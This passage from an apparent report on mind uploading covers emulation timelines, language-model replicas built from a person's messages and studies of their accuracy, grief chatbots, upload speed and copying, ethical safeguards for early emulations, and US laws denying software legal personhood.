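| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 | Mouse emulation | 2065 |
| Schons, 2026 | Human emulation, for tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
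| Collins and colleagues, 2024 | Human connectome from expansion microscopy | 2049 to 2074 |
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 | Human emulation | 2125 |

The Wellcome date is a target, and Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* calls for investment to reach it. The report put the cost of proofreading a mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion, but PATHFINDER has already made the target much more realistic. Schons now thinks a mouse brain map is possible in about five years for $100 million.

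The dates for humans are much weaker. Schons's date is for emulating a generic human brain, and it is conditional on someone first emulating a brain with under a million neurons. The neuroscientists' median date is about 80 years later than his, partly because they answered a different question. Nectome's 2028 date for a possible human upload would require researchers to skip nearly every intermediate step in the table.

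### What superhuman AI could speed up

AI will probably change all these dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AI that can do most economically valuable work in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI laboratories expect it within one to four years. Either way, it would arrive before anyone in the table expects a human emulation.

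Superhuman AI would help most with tracing and proofreading, because this work is entirely digital and every correction supplies training data for the next system. Full automation would save the $180 billion that human proofreaders would cost. AI could also write better simulation software, work out which proteins are worth labelling, and choose the most informative experiments.

Chemistry and biology limit the speed of other steps. Gels need days to set and swell, and preparing a whole brain takes at least several weeks no matter how many robots do the work. Scanning Ruth would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. Laboratories and companies worldwide currently make a few hundred comparable ones a year. An AI could design a microscope factory in an afternoon, but the factory would still need lenses, cameras and lasers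 from suppliers who had never had an order that large.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole project as much as it shortens the parts it speeds up most. If a 20-year programme involved 15 years of computer work followed by five years of laboratory work, doing the computer work 100 times faster would reduce the total to a little over five years. Further improvements in software would hardly shorten it.

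Finding the learning rules, without which an upload could not form lasting memories properly, may be the slowest laboratory work. Researchers would grow a neuron of a known type in a dish, stimulate it, fix it, and measure how its molecules had changed. Fixing kills the cell, so each test records only one moment. The memo estimates $30 to $100 per test, or about $100 million for a million tests and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows which number of tests is closer to what is needed. A hundred million would cost more than the scan, though most of the results should apply to other people too.

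Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature. Simulating the molecules instead would avoid the wait, but one simulated test would cost $20,000 to $2 million even on AI chips, and nobody has yet adapted the simulation software to run on them. On ordinary processors, a test costs 10 to 100 times more. But a simulation records the whole process, so researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer tests. A superhuman AI could make the greatest difference here by finding methods that leave out most of the molecules and still give the right answer.

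### How soon after superhuman AI

The memo's schedule starts on the day such an AI exists.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Find and check the learning rules | 3 months | 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total, if done in order | 7 months | 20 months |

The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, assuming some steps overlap, but it says the work could easily take more than 12 months. Its opening summary says "several years after AGI". Several years seems more realistic for an upload of a particular person, because the schedule allows only one or two rounds of mouse tests. The scan kills the mouse, so researchers would have to compare the emulation with earlier recordings and with other mice. A fault in the learning rules might take months to show. A careful team would repeat the tests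 on monkeys, which live much longer, before cutting up a person's brain.

More optimistic people expect AI to replace this whole procedure with devices that read a living brain from inside, such as Kurzweil's tiny machines in the blood vessels or devices like those in Chalmers's nanotransfer. One reason the memo gives for doubting that even a superintelligence could do this is the extraordinary data rate needed to get petabytes out of a living brain. That argument is weak, because sending out a finished 2-petabyte map over 100 days takes about 2 gigabits a second, which a fast home internet connection can carry. The rate becomes extraordinary only if the devices send out raw images, which would be about a million times larger. The main difficulty is building billions of devices that can measure synapses without damaging them, and nobody has a working design for one. An AI might find one,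 but it would still have to manufacture the devices and test them in animals, so the six-month minimum could turn out to be too short for this route as well.

The difference between one year and ten hardly matters for Ruth, because if the fixative worked, her brain can stay in storage for as long as someone keeps it cold. A destructive scan can only be done once, so if the technicians discover afterwards that they should have labelled another protein, they can't go back. It makes sense for her to wait, as Song suggests, until 1,000 other people have been uploaded, provided their uploads have also learned normally for years.

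## Whether a language model built from a person's records could replace an upload

A scanner for Ruth's preserved brain may be decades away, but her sister could give Ruth's messages to a language model and be talking to a digital replica of her within days. If the fixative never reached Ruth's brain, such records might be all anyone had to work from.

Reconstructive uploading would use a person's records to rebuild her. Chalmers thinks limited records might be more useful than they seem, because human brains share so much of their structure that a superintelligent AI would only have to work out how one brain differed from the rest. If it managed this for Einstein, an optimist would say that Einstein had woken from a long coma, and a pessimist would say that the AI had made a copy. Someone who thinks people survive being uploaded from a brain scan has little reason to deny that they would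 survive an equally accurate reconstruction. Chalmers himself plans to write about uploading in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him.

### From mindfiles to language models

Ray Kurzweil has kept boxes of papers that belonged to his father, a conductor who died in 1970, and hopes AI will one day recreate him. He and his daughter Amy have already made a chatbot that answers questions using only sentences his father wrote.

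Rothblatt (2008) proposed a more general method for Terasem's mindfiles, in which future software called mindware would adjust its own settings until it thought like the person the file described. In its advertising for *Virtually Human*, Macmillan calls Bina48, a talking robot based on Rothblatt's wife, "the world's most sentient robot", but this isn't evidence of sentience.

In 2008 nobody knew how to write mindware, the software meant to recreate a person from their stored records, or mindfile. Language models have since made it practical to imitate a person, because they have already learned how people in general talk and the builder only has to add what is particular to that person. Imitating someone this way does not show that a mindfile can bring back anyone's consciousness.

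### How people build a replica

The simplest way to make a language model imitate a person is to put facts about them, or samples of their writing, into the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. Years of messages make a very long prompt, so many builders use retrieval, in which software searches the archive for passages related to the current conversation and adds only those to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's writing, which changes the model itself. Someone with few records can sit for an interview.

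Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used prompting and retrieval to imitate Wellyanto. He gathered 434,085 of his messages from six platforms, took a personality test, described his writing habits and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the software fetched the 50 most relevant chunks of old messages and sent them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the test results, the description of his habits and the autobiography. It then typed the answer at 40 words a minute, so that its speed would not reveal that it was software. Each reply cost about four cents.

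### How accurate replicas are

In the first large test, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for two hours each, and gave the transcripts to a language model. They compared the model's answers with each participant's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. Participants took the survey again two weeks later, since people don't always give the same answers twice. The original model matched participants' first answers 85% as accurately as their own second answers did, according to Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Park's team has since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

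| Source of the predicted answer | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Replica given only demographic details | 60.4% |
| Replica given the interview | 69.4% |
| Replica given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these replicas closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching a person's answers as consistently as the person did. But participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share, and replicas given all the material, including the interviews, predicted their choices no better than replicas given only demographic details. People's accounts of themselves may do little to help predict how they act when generosity costs them money.

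Peng and colleagues ran a harder test. They built replicas from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the replicas and the people 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. The average correlation between a replica's answers and its original's was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence. On a measure of how close the replicas' answers came to the people's, the replicas scored 74.8%, replicas given only demographic details scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. Park's replicas probably did better partly because they used a newer model and were given answers to other questions from the same survey.

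Friends judge an imitation of someone's conversation more strictly than strangers do. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several replicas of a volunteer from ten years of private messages. Judges ranked the replicas' answers and the volunteer's own by how likely the volunteer was to have written each. Five strangers, who had read only a short profile, ranked one replica's answers above the real ones. Seven friends picked the real answers most often. Fine-tuning helped most with style and retrieval helped most with opinions, so replicas that combined the two did best. Adding older messages improved performance until the archive covered about eight years, then performance levelled off. All the replicas used a small model, and a larger one might have fooled more of the friends.

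Wellyanto's replica appeared to do better. In ten-minute text chats, his friends and colleagues had to say which of two players was really him. They chose the replica over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and over Wellyanto himself in 7 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and people are bad at this game even when all the players are human. In an earlier experiment of that kind, they identified their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds. Players also get a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, to keep them from asking things like what someone gave them for their birthday, which is the kind of question a replica is most likely to get wrong.

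### What the records leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the reason with a diary. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, so it cannot determine which of them wrote it. Suppose that a dog bit Ruth when she was six and she never mentioned it, and that a second Ruth was never bitten but wrote exactly the same messages. A replica built from those messages would be the same for both women. Whether it said that a dog had bitten her or that none had, it would be wrong about one of them. Accurate uploads of the two women would give different answers, because the bite left a trace in only one of the brains.

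By a rough calculation, the records could specify very little of a brain. Wellyanto sent 38.9% of the messages in his archive, or about 169,000 in eleven years. At seven words each, the average in his team's games, that makes 1.2 million words. If Ruth wrote at that rate for 60 years, she would leave about 6.4 million words, or 40 megabytes. A finished map of her brain's wiring would fill 2 petabytes, as the table shows.

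| Record | Approximate size | How many times larger the wiring map is |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty years of messages | 40 megabytes | 50 million |
| Every word she spoke in 70 years, at 15,000 a day | 2.3 gigabytes | 900,000 |
| Video of every waking hour for 70 years | 400 terabytes | 5 |

As the last row shows, the size of a record alone can't tell us whether it could replace an upload. A lifelong video would include the dog, but most of its data would describe walls, pavements and other people's faces. It would show what happened to Ruth but not how she remembered it.

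### Whether the missing detail matters

A defender of replicas can reply that most of the wiring doesn't matter either. Ruth loses neurons all the time and remains Ruth, and much of her brain handles functions such as balance. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult remembers only about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is not vastly more than Ruth's messages. The defender can also argue that good prediction requires a model of the causes, so a program that could predict Ruth's answer to every possible question would need something that functioned like her memories.

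Park's experiments give the first argument some support. When the team deleted 80% of each interview at random, leaving about 1,300 words, the replicas still matched 67.1% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% for the full interview. A few pages may be enough to predict many of a person's opinions. But opinions are what people most often have in common with others like them. Knowing that Ruth is religious helps to predict her view of divorce, but not what her sister whispered to her at their father's funeral. Landauer's figure doesn't solve this problem, because most of Ruth's 40 megabytes would be about everyday matters such as trains and shopping.

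The second argument is right about a perfect predictor, but nobody can train one on the few questions Ruth answered. A model can often predict those answers well from what similar people say. In Park's study, replicas given only demographic details agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Replicas that also had the interview and survey answers agreed with the simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, so they had captured something specific to that person. Peng's results suggest that much of this may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.

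None of these studies tested private memories, though it would be easy to do. Ruth could write down 200 real events that appear nowhere in her records and 200 that never happened, and the replica would have to tell them apart. Guessing would get about 200 of the 400 right and would reach 230 less than once in 500 attempts. A replica that reached 230 would have inferred something real from indirect evidence, such as Ruth's habit of avoiding houses with dogs. An upload with her memories intact should get nearly all 400 right.

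Until a replica can do this, it can't replace an upload, even for someone who thinks psychological continuity is enough for survival, because most of the memories that would have to continue are missing. The records could still be useful alongside a scan. Monday's upload could learn about the days it had missed from Ruth's messages from Tuesday to Friday, and technicians could use older messages to check what it remembered.

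### Services that imitate the dead

Startups already use emails, photos and voice recordings to simulate dead people, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Many mourners instead describe the person to an ordinary chatbot.

A language model can imitate a dead person convincingly with very little information. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, asked 16 bereaved people for a short description of someone they had lost, then used GPT-4 to write messages as that person. One man felt that he was "actually talking with my grandpa". Tone mattered more to the participants than facts, and another man said the conversation was spoiled by a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used. GPT-4 had almost no information about any of the dead, so a family's feeling that a replica is really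 Ruth would be very weak evidence that it resembles her.

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used such a chatbot for at least a month. Most said it brought relief. It was private and always available, and they could talk to it without worrying about tiring other people. One woman felt forgiven for once thinking her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. The sample probably leaves out people who tried a chatbot, disliked it and stopped within days.

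The users also changed how they saw the people they were remembering. One left out her father's sternness and gradually began to forget it. Another excused the chatbot's mistakes because his uncle had been old and forgetful. A third showed her simulated grandmother a photograph of a windy day. The chatbot replied that the woman had refused to wear her scarf that day and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up. This is the same problem as the invented memory in the diary example, with the added danger that the living person may come to believe it. The philosopher Helena Ward calls this "mnemonic distortion", according to SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026).

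Participants in both studies worried about dependence, though those in Manning's study worried more for other people than for themselves. An earlier interview study is somewhat reassuring, because most of the mourners had used their chatbots for less than a year, to get through the worst of their grief, its lead researcher, Anna Xygkou, told Undark (2024). All of these studies are small, and none can show whether users recover better or worse than they would have without a chatbot. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age.'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports a survey in which most Canadians said they would not use such a chatbot after losing their partner.

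### Whose consent a replica needs

The dead person may never have agreed to be imitated. In Li and Lan's study, the users decided what the dead would have wanted kept private. One user left out anything that might shame her family, which protected her grandmother's privacy but made the imitation less accurate. *Non-death loss and GenAI* discusses chatbots that imitate people who are still alive and so can object.

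One person's consent doesn't cover everyone else in the archive. Wellyanto could consent for himself, but 2,949 other people took part in his conversations and wrote most of the messages. He removed names, took out sensitive conversations by hand and let no other researcher see the raw messages. A grieving relative is unlikely to be so careful. The chatbot may also harm other relatives. One woman in Manning's study found the conversation meaningful but feared that her brother would become addicted to asking the chatbot questions that no answer could settle.

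Ruth could leave instructions about who may use her messages, for how long, and whether a replica must be designed to reply "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. These instructions would be hard to enforce because her sister already has years of Ruth's messages on her own phone. Her sister could leave out the messages from the week they quarreled, and the replica would then have no record that Ruth had been angry with her.

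## Life as an upload: speed, copies and mental health

Unlike a chatbot made from Ruth's messages, which does nothing between questions, an upload of Ruth would be awake between conversations, perhaps wondering when her sister would call. How long the wait felt would depend on her speedup factor, the amount of subjective time an upload experiences per unit of clock time.

### How fast an upload could run

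At normal speed, Ruth's brain model updates 10,000 times a second, so the computer has 100 microseconds to finish each step. To run her N times faster, it must finish each step in 100/N microseconds.

Under the 2026 estimate of 20,000 chips per person, each chip would simulate about 4.3 million neurons. Each neuron takes about 345 operations per step, so each chip has to do roughly 1.5 billion operations per step. At 130 trillion operations a second, a step takes about 11 microseconds.

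| Speedup | Microseconds per step | Left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 89 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 |
| 9 | 11 | Almost nothing |
| 10 | 10 | The work no longer fits |
| 100 | 1 | The work no longer fits |

The time in the last column has to cover both the synapses and the messages between chips, and one round-trip message takes about a microsecond. This limits the estimate to about fivefold.

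Ten times as many chips would cut the neuron work to about one microsecond, so Ruth could run dozens of times faster for $400,000 an hour. At a hundred times normal speed, though, a whole step would last only as long as it takes to send one message, and adding chips would not help. Software could ease this limit by sending spikes in batches, because spikes between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive anyway. One affordable set of present-day chips might manage a fivefold speedup, but that estimate may be too high because it assumes that every chip works at its peak rate with less precise numbers. At full precision the neuron work takes 22 microseconds, and even a fivefold speedup would not be possible.

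An operator could also gain speed by making each step longer. Linssen and Koene warn that overly long steps make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. In a living brain, excessive synchrony is a feature of epileptic seizures, so speeding Ruth up this way might make her ill.

Existing simulations run much slower than a brain. The Fudan simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed when its neurons fired about 30 times a second. At 7 spikes a second, which is closer to a human brain, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports 65 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity. Reaching five times normal speed from there would take a 325-fold improvement, with far more detailed neurons. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), the number of neurons on each chip depended on its memory, and the slowest chip limited the speed of all 14,012.

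Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the typical emulation to run at 1,000 times human speed. He assumes chips specialised for emulation and reversible hardware, which saves energy by running computations backwards instead of erasing their results. Neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If a circuit needed 10,000 cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, it would be about a million times faster than the neuron. But that calculation leaves out the time needed to fetch data from memory, and Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

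Hanson also gives an economic reason for his figure of a thousandfold speedup. He told the Future Thinkers podcast that a worker would want to finish a subjective career of a century or more before the job changed. The figure is a forecast for a mature industry, but the first upload would probably run slower than real time.

### Relations with biological people

| What happens outside | How long it feels at 5 times | How long it feels at 1,000 times |
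|---|---|---|
| A two-second pause in conversation | 10 seconds | 33 minutes |
| A one-minute wait for a reply | 5 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Eight hours while her sister sleeps | 40 hours | 11 months |
| A year's absence | 5 years | 1,000 years |

At five times normal speed, Ruth could comfortably exchange messages with her sister. Speech would be tedious, since a ten-second sentence would seem to her to last 50 seconds, but she could slow down for a call and speed up afterwards. At a thousand times normal speed, slowing down for calls would not be enough. If Ruth lived at that speed overnight, she would have eleven months of new experiences by breakfast, when her sister would want to continue the previous day's conversation.

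Fast uploads would also have trouble meeting one another over long distances. Hanson calculates that two people running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality. Light covers that distance there and back in 0.1 milliseconds, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. At five times human speed, the limit would be 3,000 kilometres.

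The first uploads might instead run too slowly. At 1/65 of normal speed, a year outside would feel like less than six days. If Ruth's sister had 30 years left to live, she would die within what felt to Ruth like six months. In a 2013 talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Anders Sandberg asked whether an emulation should have a right to live in real time so that it could take part in society, which would matter more to Ruth than any right to run fast.

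Running faster would also use up a life sooner. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, even if the hardware never ages. Ruth would live through two hundred years of experience in 40 calendar years at five times normal speed, but in only about ten weeks at a thousand times.

### Pauses, copies and backups

Ruth might try to save money by running slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that this works only up to a point, because halving the speed halves the computing but not the memory the emulation needs. On the 20,000 chips, memory is the main constraint even at normal speed. To free the chips, an operator would have to pause Ruth and move her to ordinary storage.

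An upload would not feel it if she were paused. She might be halfway through a sentence and find that the clock had jumped by a month, like a patient waking from a general anaesthetic. Her sister would have lived through that month and might have needed her.

Copying would feel equally uneventful to the person being copied. Hanson points out that someone would have to convince a new emulation that it was one, because its last memory would be of being human. Ruth's two uploads would at least remember agreeing to the scan, but they would still have to take in that four days were missing, that the woman they remembered being was dead, and that the other upload had an equal claim to a relationship with her sister.

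If both uploads ran on identical software and received exactly the same input, including any random noise, they would think the same thoughts indefinitely. Any difference would make them diverge. If one heard her sister's voice and the other heard a technician's, different neurons would fire immediately, and in a chaotic system their spikes would soon bear little relation to each other. By evening the two would have different memories. Their characters would probably take months or years to diverge, since a person's character changes slowly. If the uploads ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, those months could pass overnight. Hanson is unsure whether copies would stop seeing each other as the same person gradually or suddenly.

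He expects most emulations to be temporary copies, which do a short task and then end. He thinks they would regard that time as a part of their life they had chosen not to remember, like the half-hour lost after taking Parfit's sleeping pill. This is believable for an hour's work, but much less so for a month's, in which the copy might make a friend or change her mind about ending. Before agreeing to be copied, Ruth should ask whether she would accept being the copy who ends, because she and the copy will both remember agreeing.

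Backups protect against accidents in a similar way. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation could suffer a "partial death", being destroyed and then restored without its memories since the last backup. Hanson thinks emulations could afford a backup every five subjective minutes. Keeping a full copy of Ruth (at least 2 petabytes) every five minutes would use at least 576 petabytes a day. That is about $6 million worth of hard disks, compared with about $1 million to run her for the day. She would need to save only what had changed, or overwrite old backups, which would limit how far back she could go.

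A backup also preserves whatever was wrong when the operator made it. If faulty learning rules had slowly made Ruth suspicious of her family, restoring last year's version would bring back a trusting Ruth with the same faulty rules, and she would become suspicious again.

Merging two copies would be harder than restoring one. Suppose a synapse had a strength of 10 when the copies parted, and learning then raised it to 14 in one copy and lowered it to 6 in the other. Averaging the two gives 10, which erases both changes. Engineers can sometimes average two artificial neural networks trained from the same starting point and get one that works, so it might be possible to merge copies that had been apart only briefly, but nobody knows how to do this with a brain's memories. Ruth's uploads would more likely share their experiences by talking or by watching each other's recordings.

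### Freedom from illness and chosen surroundings

*Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) presents the hopeful view, in which uploads live in vivid virtual worlds suited to their minds and stay in touch with the outside world. In Hanson's scenario, emulations are poor and work most of the time, but they need never be hungry, ill, dirty or in pain, and they spend their leisure in spectacular virtual places. He thinks most would find it good to be an emulation.

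Ruth would certainly leave some illnesses behind. If cancer was killing her, the tumours outside her brain would not be in the scan. But an accurate emulation of a depressed person would be depressed, and the scan would copy any damage that dementia had already done to the brain. Treatment might be easier, since a doctor could pause the emulated brain, make a change and undo it later. Each trial would still have to run long enough to show whether she felt better.

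The hopeful view also assumes that the model gets the brain's chemistry right. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025) stresses that this includes processes that take anything from milliseconds to years. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and a few nights without sleep can make a healthy person irritable and confused. An upload with slightly wrong chemistry might feel permanently drugged. Linssen and Koene add that cheap, inaccurate emulation could create mental disorders that do not exist in nature, for which psychiatrists would have no treatment.

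### What human isolation and paralysis suggest

No one has been uploaded, so the evidence about the effects of losing senses and company comes from people who lost them for other reasons. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University in Canada paid students to lie in a small room wearing frosted goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Few lasted more than two or three days, and many began to see things that were not there. These results are a good reason never to switch on an upload before its senses work, but they are less relevant to a lively virtual world, where Ruth would have plenty to see and touch.

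Signals from inside the body may be harder to supply. When carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, people feel that they are suffocating. If a programmer set the simulated level too high, Ruth might feel this all the time, even in pleasant surroundings. Many people who lose a limb still feel pain in it, and an upload might feel such pain anywhere in the body it had lost.

Evidence from paralysis is more hopeful. People with locked-in syndrome are awake but can move little more than their eyes. In a French survey published in 2011, 47 of 65 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy, and those who had lived with the condition longer tended to be happier. Happier people may have been more willing to reply, but the survey shows that people can adapt to losing nearly all movement. It doesn't show that they could adapt to losing their bodies, because the respondents still had heartbeats, hormones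 and, in many cases, families around them.

Isolation worries people more, and speed would make it worse. United Nations rules on the treatment of prisoners define solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact, and prohibit it for more than 15 days in a row. An upload running at five times human speed would experience 15 days alone in three days of real time. At a thousand times human speed, it would take less than 22 minutes, so even a technician's coffee break could exceed the limit.

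According to figures published in 2014, about 7% of admissions to New York City's jails included solitary confinement, but these prisoners accounted for just over half of all acts of self-harm. Some were probably unwell already, and some may have hurt themselves to get out of the cell, so isolation harms an average person less than the figures suggest. Ruth could also have company that a prisoner lacks, including her other upload. Nobody knows whether two copies would comfort each other or remind each other of what they had lost.

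### Safeguards for the first emulations

Researchers would emulate animals before humans. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system". If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is doing it to an emulated mouse. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Leaving them out would be kinder, but researchers could then not use the experiment to predict whether a human upload would be in pain.

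The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects to making any conscious software. He compares it to engineering infants with mental disabilities for research, because the first conscious machines would have serious defects, would experience them, and would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. His comparison fits a generic emulation better than it fits Ruth, who can consent before the scan. But nobody can describe to her what she would be agreeing to, and a badly damaged upload could not withdraw consent.

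Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from thousands of people's scans and corrects her by trial and error. Before her thinking becomes coherent, she passes through states that resemble dreaming or psychosis. The company then tests her loyalty by deceiving her, erases her memories when she chooses badly, and uses fear to train her out of unwanted thoughts. Bradley and Saad conclude that people should delay making such systems until the ethical problems are resolved.

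The story is set in 2080 and is not meant as a forecast. In one stage, Emma lives through about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years. At five times human speed, that would take around a million copies of her and 20 billion chips, 500 times the world's estimated stock at the end of 2026. Early researchers could not cause suffering on that scale, but they could easily cause the same kind of suffering by running one faulty emulation in a psychotic state for a week.

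Testing emulations creates an ethical problem even when technicians mean well. Faults in learning may take months to appear, and by then the failed version would have months of its own memories. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems. If technicians needed 20 attempts to emulate Ruth, the successful version would remember nothing that the 19 failed ones experienced. Technicians should therefore test as much as possible on separate brain regions and on animals, and start a whole human brain only when they expect it to work.

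Sandberg thinks researchers would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations and might not be allowed to switch them off. On the 2026 estimate, running one costs $350 million a year, so a laboratory that accepted this duty would need the money before it started. The hard disks to store a paused upload would cost less than $60,000. This difference would tempt any laboratory to pause a damaged upload and put off repairing her indefinitely. The case is a good example of Chomanski's (2022) argument that the vulnerability of emulations is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. An outside body could hold the money for repairs and set a date by which the laboratory must report on them.

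Other precautions would be inexpensive. Technicians could run the first upload no faster than real time, keep somebody with her whenever she was awake, and have the software pause her automatically if the connection failed. Sandberg warns that an emulation might be unable to express its wishes, so technicians should watch for patterns of brain activity that accompany pain or panic in living people.

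Before the scan, Ruth could leave instructions about when to pause her upload, when to attempt repairs, and when to delete it and every backup. The upload might disagree with them, begging to stay awake although she was plainly confused, or asking to die an hour after waking. If she could not understand her situation, pausing her would be the best first response to either request, because technicians can reverse a pause but not a deletion. If she understood it and still wanted to end her life, Ruth's earlier instructions should not be enough to keep her running.

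## Legal status and protection from theft, coercion and torture

A person can leave instructions about when technicians should pause or delete their upload, but under present law hardly anyone would have to follow them, because the person would be dead and the upload would be a file belonging to whoever made it.

### What Ruth's upload would own and owe

Most US states count someone as dead when either their circulation and breathing or all the functions of their brain have stopped irreversibly. Ruth has to meet this test before anyone cuts up her brain. A technician who began a destructive scan while her heart was beating would be committing homicide, even if she had asked for the scan. A lawyer might later argue that her brain's functions never stopped irreversibly, because a computer now performs them. The argument would probably fail, because the definition concerns the organ, and her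 circulation has stopped irreversibly in any case.

Suppose Ruth lives in Tennessee with her husband, Tom. She owns a house worth $400,000, with $100,000 left to pay on the mortgage. She has agreed to write a cookbook and is awaiting trial for tax fraud. She dies, technicians scan her preserved brain, and an upload wakes up believing she is Ruth.

| | What happens when Ruth dies | What her upload finds |
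|---|---|---|
| Estate | It goes to the people in her will, or to her closest relatives | Tom owns the house and is paying the mortgage |
| Marriage | It ends | Tom is a widower and may have remarried |
| Debts | The estate pays what it can, and the rest usually lapses | She owes nothing, but cannot borrow |
| Contracts | Her duty to write the book ends, and the publisher may reclaim its advance from the estate | She cannot sign a new contract |
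| Criminal charges | The prosecution ends | Nobody can try her for the fraud, or for anything she does next |

The upload couldn't sue to get any of this back, because only a legal person can bring a case. Ruth's executor, who settles her estate, could hold the preservation company to its contract, but that job usually ends within a year or two, and the scan may be decades away. A trust, in which someone manages money for another's benefit, could last longer. The beneficiary normally has to be a person, so Ruth's upload might have to rely on the exceptions many states make for trusts that care for a pet, or that serve some other purpose for up to 21 years.

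Turning up alive doesn't always reverse a legal death. In 1994 an Ohio court declared Donald Miller dead, eight years after he disappeared. He came back, and in 2013 he asked a judge in person to undo the ruling. The judge refused because state law allowed only three years for such changes.

Gradual replacement avoids these problems at first. Ruth's heart never stops, so nobody signs a death certificate and she keeps her house and her marriage. Whether she would still have them after losing her last neuron depends partly on recent laws that aren't about uploading.

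### Laws that exclude software from personhood

Legal personhood is the ability to hold rights and duties. Legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws. The early laws also deny personhood to things other than AI. Idaho's covers animals and the environment, and Utah's extends to plants, weather and atmospheric gases, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

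Tennessee's law applies most clearly to uploads. Its effective date is 23 April 2026, according to the law firm Orrick. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's summary of the version the legislature passed says that "person" in the state's code does not cover AI, "a software program" or "any type of machine". A lawyer could argue that Ruth's upload isn't AI, since nobody designed or trained her, but would struggle to argue that she isn't software.

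The original bill also defined a natural person as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Senate removed that definition, according to another tracker, LegiList. Someone halfway through gradual neuron replacement could probably still call herself a person with machine parts, like a patient with a pacemaker. Once her last neuron is gone, a machine is running a human body, and the law provides no way to decide when she stopped being a person. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the bill's sponsors cited other concerns, including robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots running for office.

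Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do much more. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces its outputs by computation, a definition that fits an upload well. The state would treat an upload as nonsentient for all purposes. It could not marry, own property or run a company, and anything it earned would belong to the person responsible for operating it. That person would be liable for any harm it did and would have to keep it under proper control, so an owner who let Ruth do as she liked would be taking a legal risk. The bill was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* has similar wording. Oklahoma's House passed its own exclusion bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, and a Senate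 committee approved it in April, according to PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026).

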